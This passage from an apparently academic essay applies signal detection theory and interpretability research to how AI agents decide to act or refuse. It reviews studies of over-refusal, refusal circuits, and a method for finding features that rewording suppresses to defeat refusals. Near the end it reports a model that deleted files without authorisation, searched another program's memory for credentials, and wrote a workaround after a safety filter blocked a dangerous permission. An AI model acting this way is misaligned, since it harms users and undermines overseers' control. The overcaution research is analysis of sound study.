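A change that affects only one group changes d', so behaviour can reveal it. It also changes c, even though the threshold does not move, because the halfway point between the means does. But the last three rows are identical. Both rates depend only on the difference between a mean and the threshold, so lowering both means by 1 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 1. A high c is therefore compatible with general caution, with a reason against acting that is present in every case, and with a general lack of motivation. Testing the agent on more directories would make the estimates more precise but would not distinguish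 these explanations.

Researchers who study perception face the same problem. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that a shift in an animal's responses may come from what it perceives or from a preference for one response. Comparing two experimental conditions can separate these explanations only if the researchers know how the biases in the two conditions are related.

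Another solution is to take a second measurement. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) showed people a line, then asked them either to judge whether it was longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length with a mouse. Participants didn't know in advance which task they would get. In some conditions arrowheads made the line look longer or shorter, in others one kind of mistake lost participants five times as many points, and in others one answer was correct more often. All three manipulations can shift c (defined in this paper without the minus sign, so a positive value means a tendency to answer "longer"). The group's earlier work had found that only the arrowheads changed the length people reproduced.

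Some researchers had proposed that confidence could replace the reproduction task, because a change in what people see should affect confidence and a change in payoffs should not. In the data from 204 participants, all three manipulations affected confidence. A second measurement helps distinguish the two causes only if one of them does not affect it.

### Where a language model's criterion is

If the software always picks the more probable of a language model's two options, we know that the threshold is a logit difference of zero on every prompt. Any general reluctance to act must therefore be part of the score, as an inhibitory contribution that hardly varies from case to case, whereas counter-evidence is an inhibitory contribution that depends on the case.

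Agent B's −12 can therefore be read in two ways. If 10 of the 12 units are present whatever the directory contains, most of the inhibition works like a strict criterion. If those 10 appear only when the owner is unknown, they are counter-evidence. Measuring the inhibitory total over many prompts would distinguish the two, provided the baseline is fixed. Using another prompt as the baseline would hide the constant part.

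In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) directly measured a decision score in assistants that store a user's preferences and must decide whether to apply or suppress each one in a new context. In one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress. When asked to write the response, it reflected those same preferences strongly, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

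Jang and colleagues then compared prompts that asked for labels alone, labels followed by a fixed phrase, or labels followed by a personalised answer. Their score was the log-probability of "Apply" minus that of "Suppress", recorded before the model wrote any answer. Merely mentioning the personalised answer moved the score towards "Apply", but the model largely kept its ability to rank applicable preferences above inapplicable ones. Subtracting one constant from the score reduced leakage and mostly preserved the preferences that belonged in the response.

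This shows that the shift happens in the decision score, before any text is written, which the final responses alone could not show. It doesn't show whether the request for an answer added a push towards applying everything or weakened a general restraint. Only measuring the contributions for and against separately could distinguish these possibilities.

Another test is to change one factor at a time. If a note forbidding deletion supplies counter-evidence, removing it should increase deletions only in directories that had such a note. If the agent is cautious in general, telling it to worry less about mistakes should increase deletions everywhere. Either change could affect more than its target, so the test is stronger when combined with internal measurements.

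Asking the model about its own restraint is less reliable, because its answer depends on a separate criterion. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. A negative c in this study means a bias towards predicting refusal. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d' than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40), but its c was −0.86 and only 80% of its predictions were right, compared with 89% for GPT-5.2.

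### Measuring and moving the readiness to act

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion in 44 open-weight models. They started with two small models that had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on When2Call, a benchmark for deciding whether to call a tool. One model rarely called a tool even when it should have, and the other called one most of the time, often wrongly.

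Their own test consists of 1,880 yes-or-no questions about whether using a tool is wise in some physical situation. A rule calculates how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal:

ΔU = |state| − |state + effect of the tool|

A very dry room has a state of −2 and a humidifier an effect of +2, so ΔU is 2 − 0 = +2 and the right answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room, with a state of +3, the same humidifier gives 3 − 5 = −2. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers:

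P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the criterion. As with c in this paper, a positive τ means reluctance to act.

Of the 21 models that answered without reasoning first and had a well-determined criterion, 18 were reluctant. The median model accepted only about half of the helpful actions. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. The curve is only a rough summary, because the models responded to whether a tool helped but hardly at all to how much it helped.

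Some of this apparent reluctance was a preference for the word "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?", a model reluctant to act should have said yes more often. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for "No". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers allowed for that preference. An analyst who measured only the logits for "Yes" and "No" could have mistaken the preference for inhibition of the action.

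Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion by steering with the same direction in every case. On When2Call, this raised Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion, c, from +0.39 to −0.13. Of sixteen models, eleven moved significantly towards acting, but only four of these passed both the check against random directions and the check against directions for related traits.

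They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, so that the change persisted without steering. In Qwen3-8B, τ fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while the slope did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55). Across six other benchmarks, c moved towards acting in all 23 model-benchmark pairs they scored. Balanced accuracy rose for models that started out reluctant and mostly fell or stayed about the same for the others. When they trained the models on the correct answers instead, the slope rose by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

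The steering results illustrate the identification problem. Adding a constant push towards "yes" increases excitation, but Dong and colleagues can equally well describe it as lowering the criterion. A constant bonus for the answer token, tuned in the same way, worked about as well as steering.

A model's criterion on the physical questions did not predict its criterion, c, on When2Call (the correlation was −0.01), even though moving one also moved the other. This is evidence against each model having a single level of caution.

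### Agents that should have stopped

The open models in that study were mostly too reluctant. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found the opposite in 17 models working as agents. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or contradictory records, that makes stopping or asking the right response.

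Liu and colleagues treat abstaining as the response, so a positive c in their results means a bias towards acting. The last column of the table reverses the sign so that a positive c means reluctance to act, as above. The reversal doesn't affect d'.

| Model | d' | c as published | c with acting as the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
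| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 | −0.54 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at telling the tasks apart, but GPT-5.5 was much more likely to act. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, sensitivity hardly changed but the bias towards acting grew, which Liu and colleagues say would be expected from training that rewards action.

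The scoring probably exaggerates this bias. An agent counts as abstaining only if it refuses, asks or flags the problem in its final message. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent took no critical action but did none of these things, and those runs count as failures to abstain. The user had also requested every task, which gave the agent a reason to act that is absent from the physical questions of Dong and colleagues.

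In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Liu and colleagues regard these as failures of compliance rather than awareness. But the agent may have treated the information as a reason not to act and given other reasons more weight, or it may have given the information no weight.

Instructions to be careful shifted the criterion, c. Adding a detailed instruction to check each request and stop if a check failed lowered the published c of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.85 to 0.24 and raised the share of pairs it got entirely right from 40% to 63%. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost no bias to begin with, and the same instruction moved its c from 0.01 to −0.65 and lowered its share of correct pairs from 59% to 51%.

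Gupta and Tanwisuth tested instructions more systematically in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). They wrote 72 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) with eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, and three levels of detail. They gave these to 13 models along with safe and unsafe requests. Refusing is the response here, so a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse.

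The average c was 0.30 for prompts that prioritised refusal and 0.55 for prompts that prioritised answering, and it was lower for the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The priority explained 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of that variation in d'. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily, but had no significant effect on d'.

The estimates for the three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are based on only 28 to 30 requests each. The labels are also uncertain, since the automated judge agreed with a human rater on 69% of 105 responses from those models. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question as a non-refusal, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as abstaining, so an agent that starts asking more questions would look more cautious only in the latter study.

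### When moving the criterion also changes the evidence

Temperature is the number by which the software divides all the logits before applying softmax. Raising it makes less probable tokens more likely. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the temperature also changes a model's criterion, c. The pre-registered study covered three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions at seven temperatures. The task was to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as evidence. A negative c means being more ready to treat an answer as right.

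The criterion moved as predicted, from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to as high as −1.4 at the highest. But sensitivity also rose, by between 0.07 and 0.15. Cacioli measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, and in one case accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature changes which answers the model gives, so it changes the cases being judged as well as the threshold.

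Cacioli also found that the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. This violates the formula for d', which assumes equal spreads. Suppose the evidence for directories that should be removed has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67, while the other group still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives H = 0.73 and FA = 0.16, so d' is 1.6. Raising the threshold to 2 gives H = 0.50 and FA = 0.023, so d' rises to 2.0, which looks like better sensitivity although only the threshold has changed.

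The same could be true of some results with agents. The careful clause in *AgentAbstain* raised the d' of Gemini 3 Flash from 1.49 to 1.90, which may reflect better discrimination, unequal spreads or both. Dong and colleagues guarded against this ambiguity by also calculating the AUC from the answer probabilities, and the AUC stayed nearly constant when the criterion moved. Nobody has measured whether an agent's evidence for acting and its evidence against acting have unequal spreads.

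### Confidence and evidence against the choice

People's confidence in a choice depends on the gross contributions for and against it, not only on the net evidence. Suppose someone has 3 units of evidence for the option they choose and 1 against it, and on another occasion 6 for and 4 against. The net is 2 both times, and a decider who knows how reliable the evidence is should often be equally confident. People tend to be more confident the second time, because their confidence depends more on evidence for the chosen option than on evidence against it. Psychologists call this the positive-evidence bias.

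In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) showed people a cloud of randomly moving dots for 0.7 seconds and asked whether it was moving up or down and how sure they were. By chance, each trial contained a little more or less upward and downward motion than intended. The researchers averaged these fluctuations over trials, a method called reverse correlation. Extra motion in the chosen direction and reduced motion in the other direction predicted the choice equally well. But confidence depended mainly on extra motion in the chosen direction, and mostly on motion early in the trial.

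Upward and downward motion were partly correlated in that experiment, so Zylberberg and colleagues ran another in which people chose the brighter of two flickering patches whose brightness varied independently. The result was the same. *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments* extends the pattern beyond perception, as its title indicates.

*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* gives a reason to doubt part of this finding. A person could look only at the left patch, choosing it when it is bright and choosing the right patch when it is dim. When this person chooses left, the chosen patch is unusually bright, and when they choose right, the rejected patch is unusually dim. Averaged over trials, both the chosen and the rejected patch seem to affect the choice, even though the person never looks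 at the right patch. Equal weights in reverse correlation therefore don't prove that people weigh both sides. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018) report in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes* that variable delays and changes in the decision boundary also distort the weights.

Experiments that raise the evidence on both sides don't depend on this method. In *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy*, stronger evidence on both sides made people more confident and about 30 milliseconds faster. Neither d' nor the criterion changed reliably, and the data favoured no change in d' by about nine to one.

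One explanation of the bias is that people use a shortcut and largely ignore evidence against a choice once they have made it. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* instead attributes the bias to where people place their criteria for confidence. Judging which of two things is present requires only the difference in evidence between them, but confidence behaves as if people were judging whether a particular thing is present at all, which depends on the amount of evidence for it.

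The bias may be sensible outside the laboratory. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reports a model that reproduced the bias without being optimised to do so, and attributes it to the statistics of natural stimuli. On this account, people judge confidence in a way that suits ordinary conditions, and they keep doing so in experiments where it doesn't fit.

The task also determines which evidence counts as positive. In an experiment in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, people had to choose the display with either the most or the fewest dots, depending on the task. A larger total number of dots made the stimulus stronger, but it raised confidence only when people were looking for the most dots and lowered it when they were looking for the fewest.

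*Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* proposes that neurons differ in how strongly the competing option inhibits them. In this model, strongly inhibited neurons carry something close to the net evidence and determine the choice, while weakly inhibited neurons carry mainly the evidence for one option and determine confidence. The simulated network reproduces many of the reported effects, though other explanations also account for some of them. The gross evidence remains available in such a network after the choice, but a researcher who recorded only the neurons that determine the choice would find little more than the net evidence.

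## Suppression and conflict observed inside language models

Choices and confidence ratings give only indirect evidence of opposed contributions. In a language model, researchers can look for these contributions directly by measuring how much each component raises or lowers a logit, then removing or strengthening that component. Some of the first inhibitory components they found this way lowered the logit of the right answer.

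### Heads that lower the right answer

GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, can complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave the bag to" with the right name, "Tom". It mainly uses three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues, who worked out this mechanism, also found heads that lower the logit for "Tom" and named them negative name movers.

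It isn't obvious why training would produce such a head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for the reason by studying one of them on ordinary web text. Given the words "All's fair in love and", the model works roughly like this:

1. Earlier layers raise the logit for "love", because it has already appeared in the text.
2. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love".
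3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It improves the model's predictions on average, because a word that has just appeared is often a poor guess for the next one. In the sentence about Anna and Tom, the right answer has already appeared, so the head makes it less likely too.

They found the mechanism in the model's weights as well as in its behaviour. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities. They did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

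An inhibitory contribution therefore need not reflect evidence against a word. Nothing in the sentence is evidence against "Tom", and the head would lower any other confidently copied word in the same way. Its effect is more like a stricter criterion than counter-evidence, except that it depends on the push it opposes.

### Why removing one part understates its effect

If researchers ablate the name movers, the model no longer predicts "Tom" so confidently and the negative heads have less to suppress. The score therefore falls by less than the name movers had contributed. This kind of compensation is called self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) expresses it as

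change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

If a head has a direct effect of +3 but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 1, self-repair made up the other 2. An analyst who relied on ablation alone would report a contribution of 1.

To find out where the repair comes from, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and compared later heads' contributions before and after. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair, almost all of it through copy suppression. Some other heads acted as backups, supporting the right name only once the name movers were gone.

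The amount of repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that repair of one name mover grew steadily during fine-tuning, until a sudden shift. One hypothesis is that the growth came from more backup heads.

Self-repair complicates the test of changing one side at a time. Suppose 6 of agent B's 12 units of inhibition are there only because of the push towards deletion. Removing the push of +8 also removes those 6 units, so the score falls by 2, from −4 to −6, instead of by 8. The analyst might wrongly conclude that the push was small. Removing the inhibition would still raise the score by 12, from −4 to +8, which is the strength of the push. When inhibition responds to the push, removing the inhibition is therefore the better way to measure the push.

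### Declining to answer by default

Copy suppression adjusts the odds of single words, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, inhibition helps determine whether the model answers a question at all. Researchers found the "can't answer" circuit, described earlier, by comparing a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with one about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't recognise.

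The model answers "Basketball" to the first question and responds to the second by apologising that it can't find a record of Batkin. But when the researchers removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, it wrote "Pickleball". In the chat version, features related to sport still push towards naming one, and a parallel pathway towards the apology outweighs them, so the tendency to name a sport is present but suppressed.

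The apology comes from "can't answer" features, which are on by default because features active in almost any conversation with a user excite them. Features for unfamiliar names also excite them, and these too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the name is Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features. The name thus supports the answer both by exciting "basketball" and by inhibiting the features that lead to the apology (disinhibition).

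Interventions support most of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words expressing uncertainty. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

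The same circuit can explain some mistakes. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. It declined when asked about a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's familiar name weakly activated several of the known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model did not know the answer. Strongly inhibiting those known-answer features made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually led to a refusal.

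Work on another chat model also found directions for known and unknown entities. Steering with them made the model invent facts about unknown entities or decline questions about known ones. The directions for unknown entities reduced the attention of heads that retrieve facts. An unfamiliar name can therefore weaken the support for answering as well as strengthen the support for declining.

### Why the graph for "basketball" leaves this out

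Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from features that are on by default and −7 from features for known people. The sum is −2, which is below the feature's threshold, so its activation is 0. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so the graph for "basketball" would omit this feature, along with the +5 and the −7. A reader would see only the direct support for basketball.

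Ameisen and colleagues got around this by comparing the two questions and looking at features that were active in at least one of them. This works if the analyst already has an idea of what might have been suppressed and can write a second prompt that activates it. Without such an idea, there are far too many candidates, because the largest set of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million and only about a hundred are active at each token.

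They suggest a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, switching off the known-person features would raise the sum to +5 and reveal the "can't answer" feature. But this search would fail if there were two inhibitors of −7 each, because removing either one would still leave the sum at −2.

Analyzing the connections between features across all prompts can also miss suppression. Many of these connections are only interference, and one way to filter them out is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together. But if one feature consistently prevents another from activating, the two will rarely be active together, so the filter will remove their connection.

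A feature can also be inactive because it receives no activating input. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a dangerous request before refusing. The refusal features were weak at first, apparently because the model had not yet connected the dangerous subject with the request for instructions. When researchers activated a feature that represented the two together, the model could refuse immediately. The refusal features seem to have lacked input here, but an attribution graph would also leave out refusal features that were suppressed.

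### Scoring features that other features hold down

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, propose a way to look for suppressed features without guessing what they are. They study how five small open-weight models refuse harmful requests, and give each feature a score called Counterfactual Activation Potential, or CAP. It has three parts:

- Drive is how closely the residual stream matches the pattern that activates the feature, averaged over the prompt.
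- Suppression strength is the total inhibition from active features. Each one counts as the size of its negative connection times its average activation.
- Safety criticality is the share of refused requests that the model complies with when researchers set the feature to zero. They measure it only on requests where the feature is active.

Drive and suppression strength are averages over refused requests. Swain and Dutta convert each into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for the features they are comparing in that model. The score is then

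CAP = drive × suppression strength × safety criticality

Measuring criticality is slow, so they first selected 50 features per model that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They then ablated these features one at a time.

| Model | Features that changed at least one refusal | Highest share of refusals changed by one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 47 of 50 | 81.0% |
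| Qwen3-8B | 42 of 50 | 53.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 39 of 50 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50 of 50 | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50 of 50 | 73.3% |

Changing a single refusal is a weak criterion, but the last column shows that some features have large effects. (Swain and Dutta also report 85.2% for one feature in Gemma-2-2B, which is higher than the maximum they give for that model.) Qwen3-8B refused more requests than Gemma-2-2B and depended less on any one feature. Swain and Dutta suggest that better-aligned models spread refusal over more features.

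These ablations show that refusal depends on the features, but not that anything suppresses them. To test for suppression, Swain and Dutta compared requests that three of the models had refused with reworded versions that asked for the same thing and got a harmful answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppression of the feature with the highest CAP rose fourfold and its activation fell by 80%, from 59.6 to 11.9. For the top two features in Qwen3-8B, suppression more than tripled and activation fell by 60% and 55%. The effects were smaller in Gemma-3-4B-IT, where suppression of the top feature rose 2.3-fold and its activation fell by a third.

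They report ten features for each model. Counting all 30 gives this pattern:

| | Activation fell | Activation rose |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression rose | 19 | 2 |
| Suppression fell | 1 | 8 |

The association is strong, but the researchers chose requests on which each feature was most active, so some fall in activation was likely with any rewording. This would not explain why suppression rose. The increases in suppression are also ratios, which don't show how much of the lost activation suppression could account for. For example, one feature in Qwen3-8B lost 24 units of activation while its suppression rose 3.3-fold. A rise from 10 to 33 could account for nearly all of that loss, but a rise from 1 to 3.3 could account for only about a tenth.

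A third experiment left the request unchanged and amplified the suppressing features directly.

| Change | Average change in the feature's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

This is better evidence that suppression can cause a refusal to fail, but the amplified features might also affect the answer in other ways. Researchers could check this by amplifying them while holding the suppressed feature at its original activation. If the model still complied just as often, the effect would not depend on that feature.

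In the reverse experiment, weakening the suppressors or restoring the suppressed feature's activation rarely brought the refusal back on the reworded requests. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together. Alternatively, the rewording may have affected refusal mainly in ways other than suppressing these features. In either case, a feature can be necessary for one refusal without being enough to produce another.

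### Problems with multiplying the three terms

The drive term is supposed to measure how strongly the input pushes a feature towards activation, before suppression. But Swain and Dutta calculate it from the residual stream at the feature's own layer, which already contains the output of earlier features, including the suppressors. The result is therefore closer to a net contribution than to the excitatory total.

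Suppose a feature receives +8 of excitation and −5 of inhibition from earlier layers. Its measured drive is the sum, 3. If the inhibition grows to −12, the measured drive falls to −4, although the excitation hasn't changed. Swain and Dutta count a feature as suppressed only if its drive is positive, so their method would miss this more strongly inhibited feature, which has the same totals as agent B.

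One possible fix is to add the suppression back. In the example, 3 + 5 and −4 + 12 both give 8. In a real model the result would be only approximate, because the suppression term leaves out inhibition that arrives through attention from other tokens, and some of the negative connections it counts may be interference.

Multiplication causes a second problem. Because the first two terms are measured relative to the mean, a feature that is below average on both gets a positive product:

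| Drive | Suppression strength | Criticality | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 0.5 | +2 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 0 | +3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | +3 | 0.8 | −2.4 |

The first two features get the same score, although one is strongly driven and strongly suppressed and the other is neither. A feature with average drive gets zero however strongly other features suppress it. A high CAP therefore doesn't guarantee that all three conditions hold, though Swain and Dutta intend it to. They list the separate terms for their highest-ranked features, so readers can check whether those features meet the conditions. Excluding features with low drive or low suppression before multiplying would be safer.

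The search also leaves out any feature that is always suppressed, because every candidate has to be active on some refused requests. The method can find a safeguard that works on some prompts and fails on others, but it is less suited to finding a harmful inclination that is always suppressed.

The role of the suppressed features in Qwen3-8B is also unclear. Among the ten features compared, those with the highest CAP wrote to the residual stream in a direction pointing away from refusal. Their direct contribution may therefore count against refusal, even though removing them makes refusals less common.

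The ablation results and the comparison between refused and reworded requests don't depend on the product, so none of these problems affects them, and they are better evidence than the ranking.

### A memorised answer and a calculated one

A conflict sometimes shows up in what a model writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem from the model's training in which the area of a triangle was 24. The model calculated 24 several times but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", switched between the two numbers, and finally answered 48. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing.

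The likely cause is that the problem was labeled with the wrong answer in the training data, so training rewarded the model more for writing 48 than for writing 24. Anthropic often observed answer thrashing on mislabeled problems like this one. It did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary use during a pilot and does not expect it to be common outside training.

To check the explanation, Anthropic's researchers made an attribution graph for the answer "48" and traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also used a second model trained to describe activations in words, and its description of a token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48".

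The feature was active before the model had written anything, so copying from its own earlier output doesn't explain that activity. Copying is a simpler explanation for the later errors. Once a model has written "48" several times, the components that copy earlier text are more likely to produce it again, which could make the thrashing worse.

Here the two sides support different answers, whereas the inhibition in the Batkin case works against answering at all. Someone who saw only the final "48" could not tell whether the model was unable to do the calculation or had done it correctly before a memorised answer overrode the result. More geometry training might help with the first failure, but the second requires correcting the label and undoing what the model learned from it.

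However, this is one transcript, and the graph covers only one of its tokens. It shows where the push for 48 came from, but not how strong the push for 24 was at the same point. It also can't explain why the model switched when it did, since each new token changed the input for the next. A more direct test would be to remove the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then settled on 24.

*Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same behaviour with a variable name rather than a number. The model repeatedly wrote the wrong name while trying to write a different one. The summary reports that the behaviour occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts and is about 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. A wrongly labelled reward might also explain the variable name error, but the explanation for the geometry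 problem doesn't establish that.

### Calmness, rigour and destructive actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment closer to the example of the agent and the directory. Researchers collected sessions in which the model had taken a destructive action without proper authorisation, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each session off just before the action, had the model continue from that point many times, and measured how often it acted destructively and how often it reasoned first. They used an earlier version of the model in which such actions were more common.

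The researchers then steered the model with vectors for emotions and personality traits. They had obtained the emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories about characters who felt each emotion, and the trait vectors from models prompted to behave in different ways. The table shows the effects of adding each kind of vector, compared with subtracting it.

| Kind of vector | Examples | Reasoning first | Destructive actions |
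|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | peaceful, relaxed | less often | more often |
| Negative emotions | frustration, paranoia | more often | less often |
| Rigour | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | more often | less often |

Calmness makes an agent more destructive, and Anthropic suspects this is because positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while the others push it to stop and think, which usually leads it to consider the risks. If that is right, this could be another case of disinhibition, in which the "peaceful" vector makes the model more likely to delete files by weakening the deliberation that would have prevented it, rather than by supplying a reason to delete them.

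The same pattern appeared without steering. Sessions that led to a destructive action had higher activation of positive emotion vectors just beforehand, and lower activation of the negative emotion and rigour vectors, than similar sessions in which the model stopped to reason. This makes it less likely that the steering results are just a side effect of unusual activations.

It is less certain that steering changes destructive actions by changing how much the model deliberates. A vector could affect reasoning and destructive actions separately. The model can also either start to reason or issue a command next, so anything that makes one more likely tends to make the other less likely. Researchers could test this by supplying the same reasoning in every run and checking whether steering still changed the action. If it did, at least part of the effect would not come from changes in deliberation.

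Later training may have strengthened this restraint. Rigour vectors were more active in the finished model than in the version that had only learned to predict text, while emotion vectors were mostly similar in the two. This is consistent with later training having taught the model to deliberate before it acts. A model's recognition that it is being tested may also hold back some actions, so rigour is probably not the only general restraint.

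### The same feature on both sides

The search for login credentials mentioned earlier began when a user asked the model to fix a bug and upload the result with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the credentials to sign it, and the user replied that it had done so before. The model then escalated from looking through files to trying to read another program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, along with features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and finding a reward.

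Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. If so, the case resembles agent B, except that the balance favored acting. The features' labels alone are not enough to classify the persistence features as excitatory and the risk features as inhibitory. In the earlier steering results, the "unsafe and risky code" feature could promote a bad action or lead to a refusal, depending on its strength.

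An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each unit of the feature's activation adds 2 to the action's score by making the idea more prominent, and each unit above an activation of 2 also subtracts 5 by triggering a refusal.

| Activation | Contribution through the idea | Contribution through refusal | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | +6 | −5 | +1 |
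| 4 | +8 | −10 | −2 |

At an activation of 3, ablation and gradient-based methods give the feature opposite signs. Ablating it lowers the score by 1, so it seems to count for the action. Increasing it slightly also lowers the score, so by a gradient-based method it counts against the action. Both measurements are correct, but reporting the +6 and the −5 separately is more informative than either, though the analyst has to trace the two routes to get those numbers.

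Some independent evidence supports the negative side. The ten emotion vectors closest in direction to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for intense negative emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was weak, though, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Other sessions show that a feature with a disapproving label can be active without preventing the action. In one training task, the model had to delete files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered emptying them. In another, a safety filter blocked a setting that would have given a program dangerous permissions, and the model wrote a workaround. Features for breaking rules and for secrecy were active, but descriptions generated from the model's activations suggested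 that it treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that these features tracked the model's getting around a check rather than a judgement that doing so was wrong.

The researchers also found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted between stages of training, and they could not clearly relate these effects to changes in how active the features were. They had more success searching the training data for examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour. A list of excitatory and inhibitory features made for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the features are still there and just as active.

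## Telling a suppressed behaviour from an absent one

Three things could explain why an agent never deletes a directory during testing. Deletion is a suppressed behaviour if the agent has a drive towards it but a stronger inhibition against it. It is absent if the agent has no drive towards it. It is untriggered if the drive would appear only in response to an input that the tests did not include, such as a particular phrase in the prompt.

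Trying more prompts may uncover an untriggered behaviour, but a suppressed one can stay hidden on every prompt while the inhibition holds. The two can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent deletes directories only after a message saying that nobody will review its work. The deletions would look the same whether the message gave the agent a new reason to cut corners or weakened the caution that was holding back an existing drive.

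### Weakening the inhibition

Agents A, B and C each delete the directory 1.8% of the time. Suppose something removes a fraction f of an agent's inhibition and leaves its excitation alone. If E is the excitatory total and I the inhibitory total, then

score = E − (1 − f)·I

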